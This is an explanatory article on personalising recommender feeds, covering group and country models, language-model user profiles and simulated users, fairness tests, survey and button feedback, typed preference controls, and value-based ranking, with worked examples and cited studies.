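A flexible model can learn only what can be inferred from the log. Colin looks at the sixth post 60% of the time and clicks on it 20% of the times he looks, so he clicks 12% of the time overall. Someone who looks 20% of the time and clicks 60% of the times they look leaves the same record. If the platform moved the post to the top, where both look 90% of the time, Colin would click 18% of the time and the other person 54%. More data from the old order can't distinguish them, so the platform has to change the order and see how their clicks change.

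A model can perform well on average and still work badly for one group. Netflix engineers acknowledged in *Recommending for the World*, written around the company's global launch, that with so many countries and languages it can be hard to tell when an algorithm is failing a group of members.

Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Recommender System as Slow and Fast Thinkers*, found such subsets of users in shopping and review data. They trained one transformer on all users and measured its ranking quality with NDCG. The score was 22% lower for the 14% of users with the longest histories than for the rest. It was also 15% lower for the fifth of users with the least mainstream tastes than for the fifth with the most mainstream. The first result is the opposite of what the Last.fm and MovieLens studies would suggest. Long histories may mix more interests, and the model saw only each person's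 last 50 actions. Users with long histories had also already bought many of the obvious products, which the test excluded from the recommendations.

Shared settings can also fit a country badly. *Let the Agent Steer* (2026) describes an automated system that adjusts a shopping site's ranking formula. When the researchers started it from scratch in a second country, it raised the weight on clicks on unsponsored products from 1.0 to 3.71. The system was designed to increase sales while limiting the loss of advertising revenue, so the change is evidence that the old formula served the company's goals badly there, rather than that clicks mean something different to shoppers in that country.

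### One model with room for differences

Many systems fall between a single rule for everyone and a separate model for each person. The simplest adjustment is to give the shared model each user's country. *Market-Aware Models for Efficient Cross-Market Recommendation* does this by adjusting each item's embedding for the market. Among models trained on pairs of countries, those with this information had a higher NDCG than those without it in 85% of cases.

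Jiang and colleagues use one large model, with about a billion parameters, and add a small network for each city, mealtime or page of the app. Each small network needs only a week of data from its own setting to learn which parts of the large model's knowledge to use. The system can then use breakfast orders to help recommend dinner without having to assume that people choose both meals in the same way.

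Yuan and colleagues instead vary the amount of computation. Their system predicts quickly for most users and takes extra steps for others. NDCG rose by 8.4% for people with long histories and 3.3% for everyone else, which left the long-history group 18% behind. In one dataset, choosing at random who got the extra steps produced more than half of the total gain. The benefit therefore seems to come more from having two routes than from sending the right people down each.

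### Separate models for demographic groups

A platform could also train separate models for women and men, or for each age group. This makes the most sense for people with few records, because if a group chooses differently, its average is a better starting guess for a new member than the whole population's.

Tailoring recommendations to groups is difficult because most groups' preferences overlap heavily. Suppose 60% of women and 40% of men want a lot of novelty in their music recommendations, and there are equally many of each. Giving everyone the same amount suits half of them. Giving women more and men less suits 60%, but the other 40% now get the wrong amount because of their gender. A woman who prefers familiar music would be stereotyped, and a few weeks of her own behaviour would be a better guide to what she wants.

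Group models also create a privacy problem, because the platform must ask people for their age or gender, or guess it from their behaviour. A guess can reveal something a person chose not to disclose, and a wrong guess assigns them to the wrong model. Splitting the data by group also leaves less to train each model on. When researchers trained a book recommender on children's ratings alone, its accuracy for children fell by two thirds.

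Dividing people by country is more promising, since platforms usually know a user's country already and need it for language and licensing. Roitero, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Behavioral Heterogeneity Across Markets for Cross-Market Training of Recommender Systems*, studied 100 million Spotify users in 21 markets. Market explained more of the variation in how often users interacted with the app than age, gender or subscription type did.

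All of these effects were tiny, though. Market accounted for 1.3% of the variation, age for 0.9% and gender for 0.05%. The researchers averaged users with the same characteristics, which removes most individual differences, so the shares for individuals would be smaller still. Market accounted for about 4% of the variation in prediction accuracy, compared with 43% for the choice of input data and 31% for the choice of algorithm.

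This evidence covers how much people in different countries use an app and how easy they are to predict. Catalogues, prices and phones also differ between countries, and any of these differences could produce such gaps. A cross-cultural test of choice rules would have to give people in several countries comparable lists in random order, then check whether the same formula describes their picks.

### An experiment that could decide

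A platform could randomly assign each user to one of three models: a shared model, the same model with individual settings for attention, novelty and choice rule, or a model for the user's country or age group. For a small share of requests, it would shuffle the list and vary the number of unfamiliar items to measure people's habits directly. It would fit the individual settings on data from the first few months and score them on data from later months.

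A test of personalised settings should give some users settings fitted to somebody else. If their recommendations are as good as those of people with their own settings, the improvement came from having more varied settings, not from fitting them to each person. The platform would also have to report results separately by country, length of history and type of taste, because the overall average can hide harm to a small group. If recommendations get 20% worse for 5% of users, the average falls by only 1%.

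A national model usually has less data than a global one, which also affects how they compare. Roitero and colleagues set out training schemes that could separate the effect of data quantity from that of local differences. The schemes train on a single market's own data, an equal share from every market, or an equal share from every market except the one under test. If a model trained on local data outperforms one trained on the same amount of mixed data, people in that market differ in ways the shared model fails to learn. The full global model might still outperform the local one because it has so much more data. In that case, the platform should keep the shared model and add a local adjustment.

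## Language models as descriptions of users and as stand-ins for them

A platform can adjust a shared model for a group only if it has enough records from that group, and new and light users leave few. Language models can add information from the text they were trained on, and engineers use them in two ways. A language model can turn a person's profile or history into a description or an embedding that helps rank items for that person. It can also simulate the person, so that engineers can test a recommender before real people use it.

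### How LinkedIn turns a profile into posts

LinkedIn uses the first approach to find posts from outside a member's network. *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models* gives the steps:

1. LinkedIn writes out the member's name, headline, jobs, education, skills, location and languages as text, followed by posts the member has reacted to.
2. A version of Meta's Llama 3 language model processes this text. LinkedIn averages the model's internal numbers over all the tokens, which produces an embedding with 3,072 entries.
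3. The same model turns each post into an embedding, using its text, its author's details and its popularity.
4. When the member opens the feed, LinkedIn finds the 1,000 posts whose embeddings are most similar to the member's, leaving out posts in languages the member doesn't understand.
5. The ranking model puts these candidates in order.

LinkedIn trained Llama on five million pairs of members and posts from its own logs. To see how much this helped, engineers took the posts that the ranking model rated highest for each member and checked how many were also in the top ten when ranked using Llama's embeddings. Choosing at random found 7% of them, Llama without the extra training found 24%, and the trained version found 42%. So about half of the improvement over chance came from what Llama had already learned from ordinary text.

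That is a lot for a model with no training on LinkedIn's logs, but the test measures agreement with LinkedIn's ranking model, not with what members want. The text also included members' past reactions, so the 24% doesn't show how much a profile helps on its own.

### What the training text adds

Suppose Ruth joins LinkedIn, lists bus driving and accordion repair on her profile, and hasn't yet reacted to anything. A model trained only on clicks would need other accordion repairers to learn from. Llama can find suitable posts even if no other member shares her trade, because its training text links accordions with reeds, bellows and folk festivals. This still pools information from other people, but they are people who wrote about accordions and bus drivers, not people who behave like Ruth. Text about bus drivers is largely about buses, which she may not want to read about.

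LinkedIn's live test suggests that the text helps most for members with little recorded behaviour. The number of members taking professional actions each day, such as commenting or reading a post at length, rose by 0.2% overall but by 1.17% among members who visit infrequently and those with few connections. The new system replaced several retrieval methods at once, though, so the text may not be the only cause of the increase.

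LinkedIn has since extended the idea. Net Influencer reports that LinkedIn's engineers described inferring a new member's likely interests from the profile alone. The newer model that Hutchinson described in November 2026 compares each post with a member's topics, location, job title, company, industry, seniority and education. These are sensible attributes to match on a professional network, but they describe members less well when their interests lie outside their careers.

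Text profiles are less useful when a platform has plenty of behavioural data. *When LLM-Based User Profiling Adds Value in Production Streaming Recommendation* (2026) compared two kinds of profile written by a language model with a simple average of item embeddings. Across all viewers, recommendations based on the written profiles had 31% and 22% fewer of the right titles in the top ten than those based on the average. The written profiles did better only for "explorers", viewers without settled habits. Explorers were a minority, so their gain did not show in the overall result.

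### Whether people recognise themselves

People can check a written profile of themselves, unlike an embedding. In *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*, Sguerra, Epure and colleagues (2025) asked 64 employees of the streaming service Deezer to check profiles of their musical taste. Three language models wrote the profiles from 15 of the tracks each person had played most over periods ranging from a month to a year. Participants rated their own 12 profiles, mixed in with five written for other people, on a scale from 1 to 7.

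Participants generally rated their own profiles higher. People who listened to a narrow range of music recognised themselves more readily than those with broad tastes, as did older participants compared with younger ones. Ratings fell as the share of rap increased and rose with the share of metal, even after the researchers adjusted for age and listening habits. The cause could be the models or the genre labels they received, but 64 people at one company are too few to establish the cause.

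One participant's list included Latin pop, electronic music and a track for helping dogs sleep. Google's Gemini wrote a profile noting that this person also seemed to use music for relaxation, and the profile scored 7. DeepSeek's profile left that out and scored 4. Another participant was sad to see no mention of genres they loved but seldom played because they didn't know how to find good tracks, a preference no language model could have recovered from the log.

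People's ratings of their profiles were only weakly related to how well the profiles worked for recommendation. Listeners who preferred popular tracks got more accurate recommendations but didn't recognise themselves in their profiles any more than other listeners did. Judging the profiles only by recommendation accuracy would therefore miss some of the people they described badly.

### Building a simulated user

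For the second use, *Mirroring Users* (2025) gives a compact definition. A simulator receives a person's memory $M$, meaning their profile and history, and a list $L$ of $k$ items. It gives each possible choice $a_i$ a probability:

$$P_\theta(a_i\mid M,L),\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{k}P_\theta(a_i\mid M,L)=1$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the language model's parameters. This is a choice model that uses a language model instead of a formula such as the logit.

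Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Offline A/B Testing*, built a more elaborate version. Their simulator first gives a language model a few of a real person's past actions and has it invent five candidate personas, each with an age, an occupation and a personality. It then uses a second prompt to score how well each persona fits the person's history, and keeps the best one.

The simulated user also has a memory of past choices and of feelings such as tiredness, and a daily schedule that determines when and why it opens the app. At each screen, the language model marks every item "watch" or "skip", then chooses an action such as clicking, scrolling on or leaving. It adds a note about the experience to the memory before the next screen.

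If Ruth's log contained mostly accordion videos, her persona might be a retired folk musician. That persona would fit her history well but be wrong about nearly everything else, and every later choice would depend on it.

### How well simulated users predict real ones

Bougie and colleagues asked 1,000 simulated users which of 20 items their human counterparts had chosen. When half of the films in the MovieLens test were real choices, the answers were right 82% of the time. When only a tenth were, accuracy fell to 71%, below the 90% that answering "no" to every film would have scored. MovieLens is also a weak test for language models because some have memorised parts of it, according to *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations* (2026).

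A more convincing test used 55 past experiments on a food platform. The simulator received only information from before each experiment and predicted how many pages people would visit under each version of the recommender. Its predictions were closer to the real results than rival simulators' predictions were. In a live deployment, settings chosen using the simulator produced a satisfaction score of 4.24, compared with 3.86 for settings chosen using NDCG.

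Simulated users can help engineers choose between versions of a recommender. But these comparisons rely on averages over all users, which a simulator could predict well by imitating heavy users. The tests on public datasets also excluded people with fewer than 20 recorded actions.

Simulated users may be especially poor at imitating people who give up. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared them with customers in 2,790 real sales conversations. After a sales pitch, simulated customers kept deliberating 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real ones. The simulation was least accurate for people who didn't buy. Testing a feed on such users could therefore fail to show that it drives real people away.

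Randomly assigning people to two recommenders makes the groups alike on average, which is one of the main advantages of a real experiment over a simulated one. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) argues that changing what a simulated user sees can also change the kind of person the language model simulates. If one recommender offers opera and the other offers wrestling, the model may play a richer or better-educated person when offered opera. A difference in satisfaction could then reflect the change of person rather than the recommenders. Specifying more of the person's characteristics in advance reduces this problem, but engineers have to know which ones matter.

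### Digital twins and the missing variety

A *digital twin* is a language model given detailed information about one person and asked to answer as that person would. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested twins of 1,784 Americans in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, from sharing news to accepting hiring algorithms. They gave each twin its human counterpart's answers to more than 500 earlier questions.

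Accuracy here is 1 minus the average gap between a person's answer and their twin's, divided by the scale's range. If Ruth answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.83. The correlation shows whether people who gave higher answers also had twins who gave higher answers.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no language model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
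| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full history made twins somewhat better at telling people apart, but hardly any better at giving a particular person's answer. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a more encouraging earlier result, in which twins built from interviews scored 0.83 on a standard social survey, compared with 0.74 for twins built from demographics alone. Those scores are relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers, so they aren't comparable with the ones in the table. The gain may also have been larger because the interviews and the survey covered some of the same topics. Peng and colleagues could not check this because the data are private.

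The twins' answers varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes. Shrinkage also narrows predictions, often for good reason, but a simulated population needs to vary as much as the real one. Suppose 70 of 100 people with similar short histories would choose the football row and 30 would choose the accordion bellows video. If each stand-in makes its most likely choice, all 100 choose football, and the test suggests that nobody would miss the accordion videos.

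The twins' answers were also stereotyped. On a scale from 0 to 1, they differed by an average of 0.132 from those of twins given only demographic facts, and by 0.252 from the real people's. The language model may not be the only cause of the errors, because 500 survey answers are apparently a limited guide to a person's next answer. When Peng and colleagues trained a conventional prediction model on the same histories and up to 650 people's answers to each new question, the correlation between its predictions and the real answers stayed below 0.29.

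Language-model twins of people under-reported how much those people used Netflix and TikTok. They were also more likely than people to choose content to influence future recommendations, so a platform that tested its feed on them would overestimate how deliberately users shape it.

### Who gets the least accurate stand-in

Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. This partly matches the 2023 study *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, by Shibani Santurkar and others, which found that the models of the time reflected the opinions of wealthy and liberal groups.

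*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison between groups, although it studied shopping assistants, not recommenders. Participants asked an assistant based on GPT-4o to carry out tasks such as returning an order. The researchers compared how often the assistant succeeded with real customers and with simulated ones, at six levels of difficulty. The simulation error is the average gap between the two success rates, in percentage points.

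| Group | Success with real customers | Simulation error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| Standard American English, 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| Standard American English, 55+ | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| African American Vernacular English, 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| African American Vernacular English, 55+ | 33.4% | 20.5 |
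| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

Most groups had about 40 people, who completed four tasks each. With so few, chance alone would produce an error of four or five points even if the simulated customers matched a group perfectly. The gap between the two American dialects is harder to attribute to chance, since it appears at every age. But the study compared every group with the same generic simulated customers, so it shows only whom the default customer resembles. It doesn't test whether a language model could imitate an older speaker of African American Vernacular English if asked to.

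Newer models haven't reliably fixed these problems. Peng and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and neither produced better twins overall than the older GPT-4.1. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulators with 451 people on customer-service tasks. On an index of similarity to real users, different batches of people scored 92.7 against one another, and the best simulator scored 76.0. GPT-5.1 scored 73.5, barely more than the older GPT-4o-mini at 72.1. The simulated customers were too cooperative, too alike and too generous in their ratings. Training a model to be a helpful assistant may make it worse at simulating an impatient customer.

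### Changing one fact about the user

Language models can also treat two people differently because of a single word. Researchers test for this by keeping a person's history fixed and changing only a stated characteristic. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026), for example, compares the recommendations a model gives when the prompt includes "The user is a woman" with those it gives for "The user is a man", and does the same for age and race. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) applies the method to nationality, but in requests for advice.

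Suppose Ruth's two lists of ten share six videos. Language models often give different answers to the same request, so the researchers should run the same prompt twice before attributing the difference to the word "woman". If the lists from two identical prompts also share about six videos, the test provides no evidence that the word affected the recommendations.

Identical lists wouldn't prove that gender has no influence either, because a model may infer gender from the history, which both prompts contain. *Fair on the Surface?* therefore also compares the model's internal representations, which can differ even when the lists match. Such a difference doesn't harm Ruth by itself, but it could affect her recommendations after a small change to the prompt or the catalogue. LinkedIn's text includes each member's name, which often suggests a gender or ethnicity, but its paper reports no test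 that changes only the name.

*FAIDER* (2026) describes a way to make recommendations less sensitive to users' stated characteristics. On film data from MovieLens and shopping data from Amazon, it reduced this sensitivity by 20% to 45% compared with an earlier method, *FACTER*, and recommended more of the items people had chosen. Compared with no correction, it recommended about as many of those items on Amazon but fewer on MovieLens. So some of the influence it removed on Amazon was probably stereotype with no predictive value, while on MovieLens it may also have removed some useful information.

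### When a difference is useful

*Reproducing FACTER* (2026) sets out the standard behind these tests, which is that recommendations should stay the same whatever the stated gender, age or occupation. This is too strict for some purposes. A 12-year-old and a 40-year-old who both liked one adventure film shouldn't necessarily get the same list, and a person's country determines which films a service may show.

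Whether a difference is informative depends partly on how much other data the platform has about the user. Suppose 60% of men and 40% of women finish accordion videos. For a new user with no history, a 20-point difference in the prediction is reasonable. With the shrinkage formula and $k$ = 10, the difference should fall to 10 points after ten relevant actions and to less than 2 after a hundred. If changing "man" to "woman" still moves the prediction by 20 points for someone with a hundred actions, the model is not using the better evidence in that person's history.

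The difference between groups in a model's predictions should also be no larger than the difference in their behaviour. A language model learns about groups from what people write, which may exaggerate how much they differ. If the word "woman" lowers a newcomer's predicted interest in accordions by 40 points when the real gap is 20, half of the drop is stereotype. A platform can check this against its logs, but if it had shown accordions mainly to men for years, the logs would make the real gap look larger than it is.

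An accurate prediction can still be unfair. If women had clicked less often on adverts for engineering jobs, a recommender could use that pattern to predict clicks and show women fewer of those adverts. A woman loses little if an app wrongly guesses from her gender that she'd rather not watch a video about bellows. She could lose much more if she never sees a job she would have applied for, so a platform has a much stronger reason to ignore gender when showing job adverts, even if that makes its predictions somewhat less accurate.

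## What changes when users are asked directly

A platform can ask Ruth what she wants instead of guessing from her record or from what a language model has read about people like her. It might show a survey under a video, offer a "not interested" button, or let her type what she would like to see. But few people respond, so the platform still has to predict everyone else's answers.

### How a survey enters the ranking

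Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how this works in Reels, Facebook's short-video feed:

1. Each day, Meta picks some viewing sessions at random and asks, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" People answer on a scale from 1 to 5.
2. Meta reduces each answer to a yes or a no, and weights the answers to correct for differences in who saw the survey and who replied.
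3. A small model learns to predict the answers, mainly from what the ranking model already predicts about the same person and video.
4. Meta applies the small model to people who never saw the survey. Videos with a high predicted match get a modest boost, and those with a low one move down.

TikTok has used a similar method. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) adds each predicted survey answer to the usual weighted sum, alongside predicted likes and follows.

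In the first example of Ruth's feed, the bellows video scored 0.50 and the football row scored 1.04. Suppose the survey model gives a 70% chance that she would say the bellows video matches her interests, and a 20% chance for the football row. If that answer has a weight of 2, the bellows video ranks first, with 1.90 to the football row's 1.44. If the weight is 0.5, the football row stays first, with 1.14 to 0.85. In the second case, the platform ranks the wrong video first even though it asked the right question, because it gave the answer too little weight.

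The weight needed also depends on how much history the model has for Ruth. If it has little, its predictions will be closer to the average, perhaps 45% and 35%. The weight would then have to exceed 5.4 to change the order, compared with 1.08 before. Meta lists improving service for people with short histories as a problem it still has to solve.

According to the survey, only 48.3% of the videos that Meta's older rule classed as matching a person's interests actually did. The new model raised that to 63.2%, and raised overall accuracy from 59.5% to 71.5%. Meta's figures imply that about 39% of the rated videos were a match, so calling every video a mismatch would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rule.

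In a live test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. This is good evidence that survey answers can improve a feed. But the ratings came from people willing to answer surveys, and the model had apparently learned to predict answers to much the same question. The test also can't show what Meta would do if better ratings came with lower engagement, since both went up.

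After TikTok launched its survey model, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. These results provide a more independent check because people take those actions without seeing a survey, although few people take them.

### Who answers

The Chinese video company Kuaishou shows a survey on about 0.5% of video views, and people click on fewer than 2% of those surveys, according to *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026). That is less than one answer per 10,000 views. At this rate, someone who watches 100 videos a day would give fewer than four answers a year.

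Such a low response rate would do little harm if the people who answered were typical. Suppose a platform shows 10,000 people a survey about the football row, and its keenest users are ten times as likely as others to answer:

| | People asked | Actually satisfied | Chance of answering | Answers | Answers of "satisfied" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen users | 2,000 | 80% | 5% | 100 | 80 |
| Other users | 8,000 | 30% | 0.5% | 40 | 12 |
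| Everyone | 10,000 | 40% | 1.4% | 140 | 92 |

Of the 140 answers, 92 (66%) are "satisfied", although only 40% of the people asked were satisfied. Inverse propensity weighting brings the estimate down to 40%, here by counting each keen user's answer 20 times and every other answer 200 times.

TikTok makes this correction by training a second model to predict who will submit an answer. One of the model's most important inputs is the number of surveys a person has already answered, so many answers seem to come from the same people.

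The correction fails if people's willingness to answer depends on what they would say. Suppose the other users still give 40 answers, but annoyed users are more likely to reply, so 34 of the answers are dissatisfied and six are satisfied. The response rate hasn't changed, so the weights stay the same, and the estimate drops to 28%. Collecting more answers in the same way wouldn't reveal the error.

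Studies of ordinary surveys suggest that people's willingness to answer depends on more than how much they use a service. Kostadintcheva, Kuha and Sturgis (2025), in *Survey Experience and Nonresponse in an Online Probability Panel*, found that personality strongly affected whether panel members responded to an invitation. Members were also more likely to skip a survey if they had found an earlier one long or unenjoyable. App users may behave differently from people who have joined a survey panel, but a platform that records only clicks and views would have trouble correcting for the effect of personality on who responds.

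Kuaishou asks viewers about a video only after they have watched at least seven seconds or half of it. This makes the answers better informed but leaves out everyone who swiped away immediately, including those who disliked the video most.

The few survey answers can also have little effect on training, because records of behaviour vastly outnumber them. Li and colleagues therefore gave survey answers their own small set of parameters. They also trained the main model on pairs of videos to give the higher score to the one people preferred. In live tests, this improved Kuaishou's measures of satisfaction.

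To check that the answers were meaningful, the researchers compared them with behaviour. People who said they were dissatisfied with a video had engaged with it less than they usually did, which suggests they weren't answering at random. But a survey is most useful when its answers differ from what behaviour suggests, and an average correlation can't show which is right in those cases.

### Buttons that few people press

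Facebook added "Show more" and "Show less" buttons to some posts in 2022. It later renamed them "Interested" and "Not interested", according to Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022). Search Engine Land's *Facebook offers new ways to customize your feed* reports that, at launch, "Show more" raised a post's ranking score only temporarily.

People rarely press buttons that let them say what they want to see in their feeds. In Meta's *The new AI-powered feature designed to improve Feed for everyone* (2022), engineers said that someone might press one of these buttons once a month but like or comment on posts every day. Presses were a few orders of magnitude rarer than such interactions. Because they had so little button data, the engineers first trained a model to predict actions such as likes and shares, then used the button data to adjust it.

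They trained the model only on button presses, because counting pressing neither button as a "no" would have made it predict almost no interest for many users. The model therefore predicts which of the two buttons Ruth would choose if she had to press one.

Meta applies those predictions to people who have never used the buttons, so presses by users with similar histories can still move posts up or down their feeds. A button that appears to give each person control over their own feed therefore also gives the few users who press it some influence over everyone else's.

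The meaning of a button press can also be unclear. Someone who presses "Show less" on a cousin's post about a new car may want fewer posts about cars or fewer posts from the cousin. Meta found that people sometimes like a post and then ask to see less of the same, perhaps because they have seen enough of it.

### Preferences in the user's own words

People can be more specific when they type. Meta introduced its "Your Algorithm" feature for Instagram's Reels in December 2025 and extended it to Instagram's Feed and Explore in June 2026. It brought the feature to Facebook in October, as Sunil (2026) reported in *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*.

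Facebook shows users the interests it has inferred from their actions and lets them add or remove topics. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a chatbot prompt where users can also type what they want. After someone presses "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may ask what they liked or disliked. Ruth could remove football, add accordion repair, and explain that she wants repair videos but not adverts for accordions.

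A language model interprets these requests, and Meta combines them with existing signals such as viewing and engagement. Meta says recommendations can change within the same session. The system gives a newly added interest extra weight for a limited period, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*.

Postoria's *Facebook's Your Algorithm* (2026), a guide for brands, points out that the announcement gave no formula for this weighting. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how much one typed sentence counts compared with two years of watching football.

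Typed requests can reveal tastes that don't appear in any log. The Deezer listener who loved certain genres but seldom played them could have named those genres. Ruth could ask for accordion videos even if the retrieval system had never shown her one.

Typed requests on Threads, Meta's text-based app, were set to last three days at launch, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*. Meta's examples included asking for more posts during live basketball games and fewer about a television show the user hadn't watched yet. People can also repost someone else's request to try it on their own feed.

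### When later behaviour contradicts an instruction

Suppose Ruth asks a platform on Monday to show her fewer football arguments, then watches one to the end on Tuesday. The platform could conclude that she has changed her mind, or that she still finds them hard to resist and was right to ask for fewer.

In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, Trattner (2026) argues that a user's explicit instruction should normally take priority over their clicks. Trattner, who researches news recommenders, imagines someone who reads about a serious illness for two weeks while a friend awaits test results. The results are reassuring, but the feed may keep showing articles about the illness. If the reader asks it to stop, a system that treats the request as one more signal could let later clicks outweigh it.

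An instruction can also weaken just because time passes. Suppose Ruth's request subtracts 0.8 from the score of football arguments, and the effect halves every week. The football argument immediately drops from 1.04 to 0.24, below the bellows video's 0.50. After four days, the request subtracts only about 0.54 and the football argument ranks above the video again, although Ruth has done nothing to suggest that she wants it.

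Trattner wants a pause or removal to last for its stated period unless the user deliberately changes it. Platforms should also let people suspend one inferred interest without losing the rest, and explain what will replace it. They could still adjust how they apply softer requests, such as "show less", based on the user's behaviour.

The argument for letting behaviour override instructions is that people can be wrong about what they will enjoy and can forget settings they chose months ago. A platform can also misunderstand their instructions. If it interprets Ruth's request for "fewer football arguments" as "no football", her later clicks on match highlights are evidence of the mistake.

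Searching for a football club or following it is a deliberate act, much like typing a request, while finishing a video that the app played automatically may be the impulsive behaviour the user was trying to avoid. A system could reasonably let deliberate acts revise her instruction, or ask her whether she still wants it, without treating every completed video as a change of mind.

Existing controls are limited in different ways. TikTok says its topic controls don't eliminate a subject entirely. Instagram lets people reset their recommendations, but then starts learning from their behaviour again. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend permanent resets and feedback with lasting effects, though following them is voluntary.

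Trattner proposes testing whether an excluded topic returns early and whether "show less" reduces a topic's frequency compared with a suitable baseline. Researchers could use pairs of automated accounts with the same history. They would type an instruction about football into one account in each pair, then play the same amount of football video on both. If the two feeds became alike within a week, the instruction would have had little lasting effect.

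### Feeds ranked by chosen values

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, tested another form of control on people's own X feeds, using a ranking the researchers built. People could choose how much their feeds should favour each of the 19 Schwartz values, such as caring, tradition and achievement.

GPT-4o scored each post from 0 to 6 on every value. Its scores were, on average, slightly closer to the consensus of human raters than a single rater's were. If $w_v$ is the user's weight on value $v$, from −1 to 1, and $x_{iv}$ is the strength of that value in post $i$, then

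$$\text{score}_i=\sum_{v=1}^{19}w_v\,x_{iv}$$

Suppose Ruth gives caring a weight of 1, tradition 0.25 and achievement −0.5, and leaves the rest at zero:

| Post | Caring | Tradition | Achievement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours drive pensioners to hospital | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Village revives an old folk dance | 1 | 6 | 0 | 2.5 |
| How to mend accordion bellows | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Salesman celebrates a record year | 0 | 0 | 4 | −2 |

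The order reflects the values Ruth chose, but it puts the bellows video third because mending bellows expresses none of them. The 19 values leave out most of what makes a post interesting to a particular person. A platform would probably have to combine the values with predictions of interest, which Jahanbakhsh and colleagues say is possible.

In the first experiment, 141 American users filled in a 57-item questionnaire about their values. For each trial, the researchers collected about 270 posts from the participant's For You feed and ranked them by one of that person's most important values. Participants then saw the top 20 posts beside X's top 20 and said which feed contained more of that value. They were right 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

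Participants recognised some values more easily than others. They identified the right feed 90% of the time for caring, but only 47% of the time for interpersonal conformity, which means avoiding upsetting other people. The 47% figure comes from just 17 trials.

The second experiment gave 250 people sliders and let each person adjust up to one, two, three, four or five of them, or all 19. Those who changed one slider later recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who changed more than one. Adding more sliders made little further difference, and people didn't find the larger sets significantly harder to use.

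Among the 47 people who could move every slider, the average correlation between a person's settings and their questionnaire answers was 0.39. So people tended to ask for values they held, but the match was loose. It may have been closer than it would otherwise have been, because participants were instructed to create the feed that best matched their values.

The new rankings were almost unrelated to X's. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for two identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones, averaged 0.06. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current rankings don't reflect the values users want to see. Their conclusion is consistent with the audit by Epstein and colleagues, but a τ near zero is weak evidence for it, because ranking the posts by an arbitrary feature would probably give a similar result.

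These experiments show that ordinary people can control a feed and recognise the result. But the main test measured whether people could identify the feed, not whether they preferred it. Each person used it for a single session, and it contained only posts that X had already selected. It is not known whether people would keep using such a feed for months.

### Aspirations and narrower feeds

People may ask for a feed that suits the person they would like to be. In the news experiment by Khambatta and colleagues, people felt better off with articles chosen for their ideal preferences but enjoyed them less. Neither enjoyment nor feeling better off obviously reveals a person's true preference, so a platform that asks users still has to choose which question to ask. A different video could rank first depending on whether it asks "Were you satisfied?", "Does this match your interests?" or "Which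 values matter to you?"

Meta's question is also biased, and training on the answers could favour interests people already recognise over ones they might develop. Someone who has never seen an accordion repaired may enjoy their first video of it and still answer that it doesn't match their interests. Meta reports that its survey model increased the delivery of niche videos, but the model may be serving existing niche interests better without showing people a wider range of subjects.

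Value controls could narrow feeds more directly, because users can turn down values that oppose their own. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge this risk of a filter bubble and suggest limiting how far one person's settings can differ from other people's, or seeking out posts that express opposing values but are still widely appreciated. Both remedies would override part of what the user asked for.

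In the experiment, all 19 values became more prominent on average, because the ranking favoured posts that expressed any values at all. But this average combines people who chose very different settings. If half of them turned tradition up and the other half turned it down, its average prominence could stay the same even as it disappeared from half of the feeds. Engagement ranking can narrow feeds too, so it would be more useful to compare how much each person's range of values changes under the two kinds of ranking, over a much longer period.

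Controls also do little for people who never open them. Trattner notes that they can't replace safe defaults. If only keen users correct their feeds, the gap in recommendation quality between keen and light users could grow, and the platform would get more explicit feedback from the group it already had the most data on.

### A feed without profiling

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders and how users can influence them. Article 38 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to assess or predict things such as someone's interests or behaviour.

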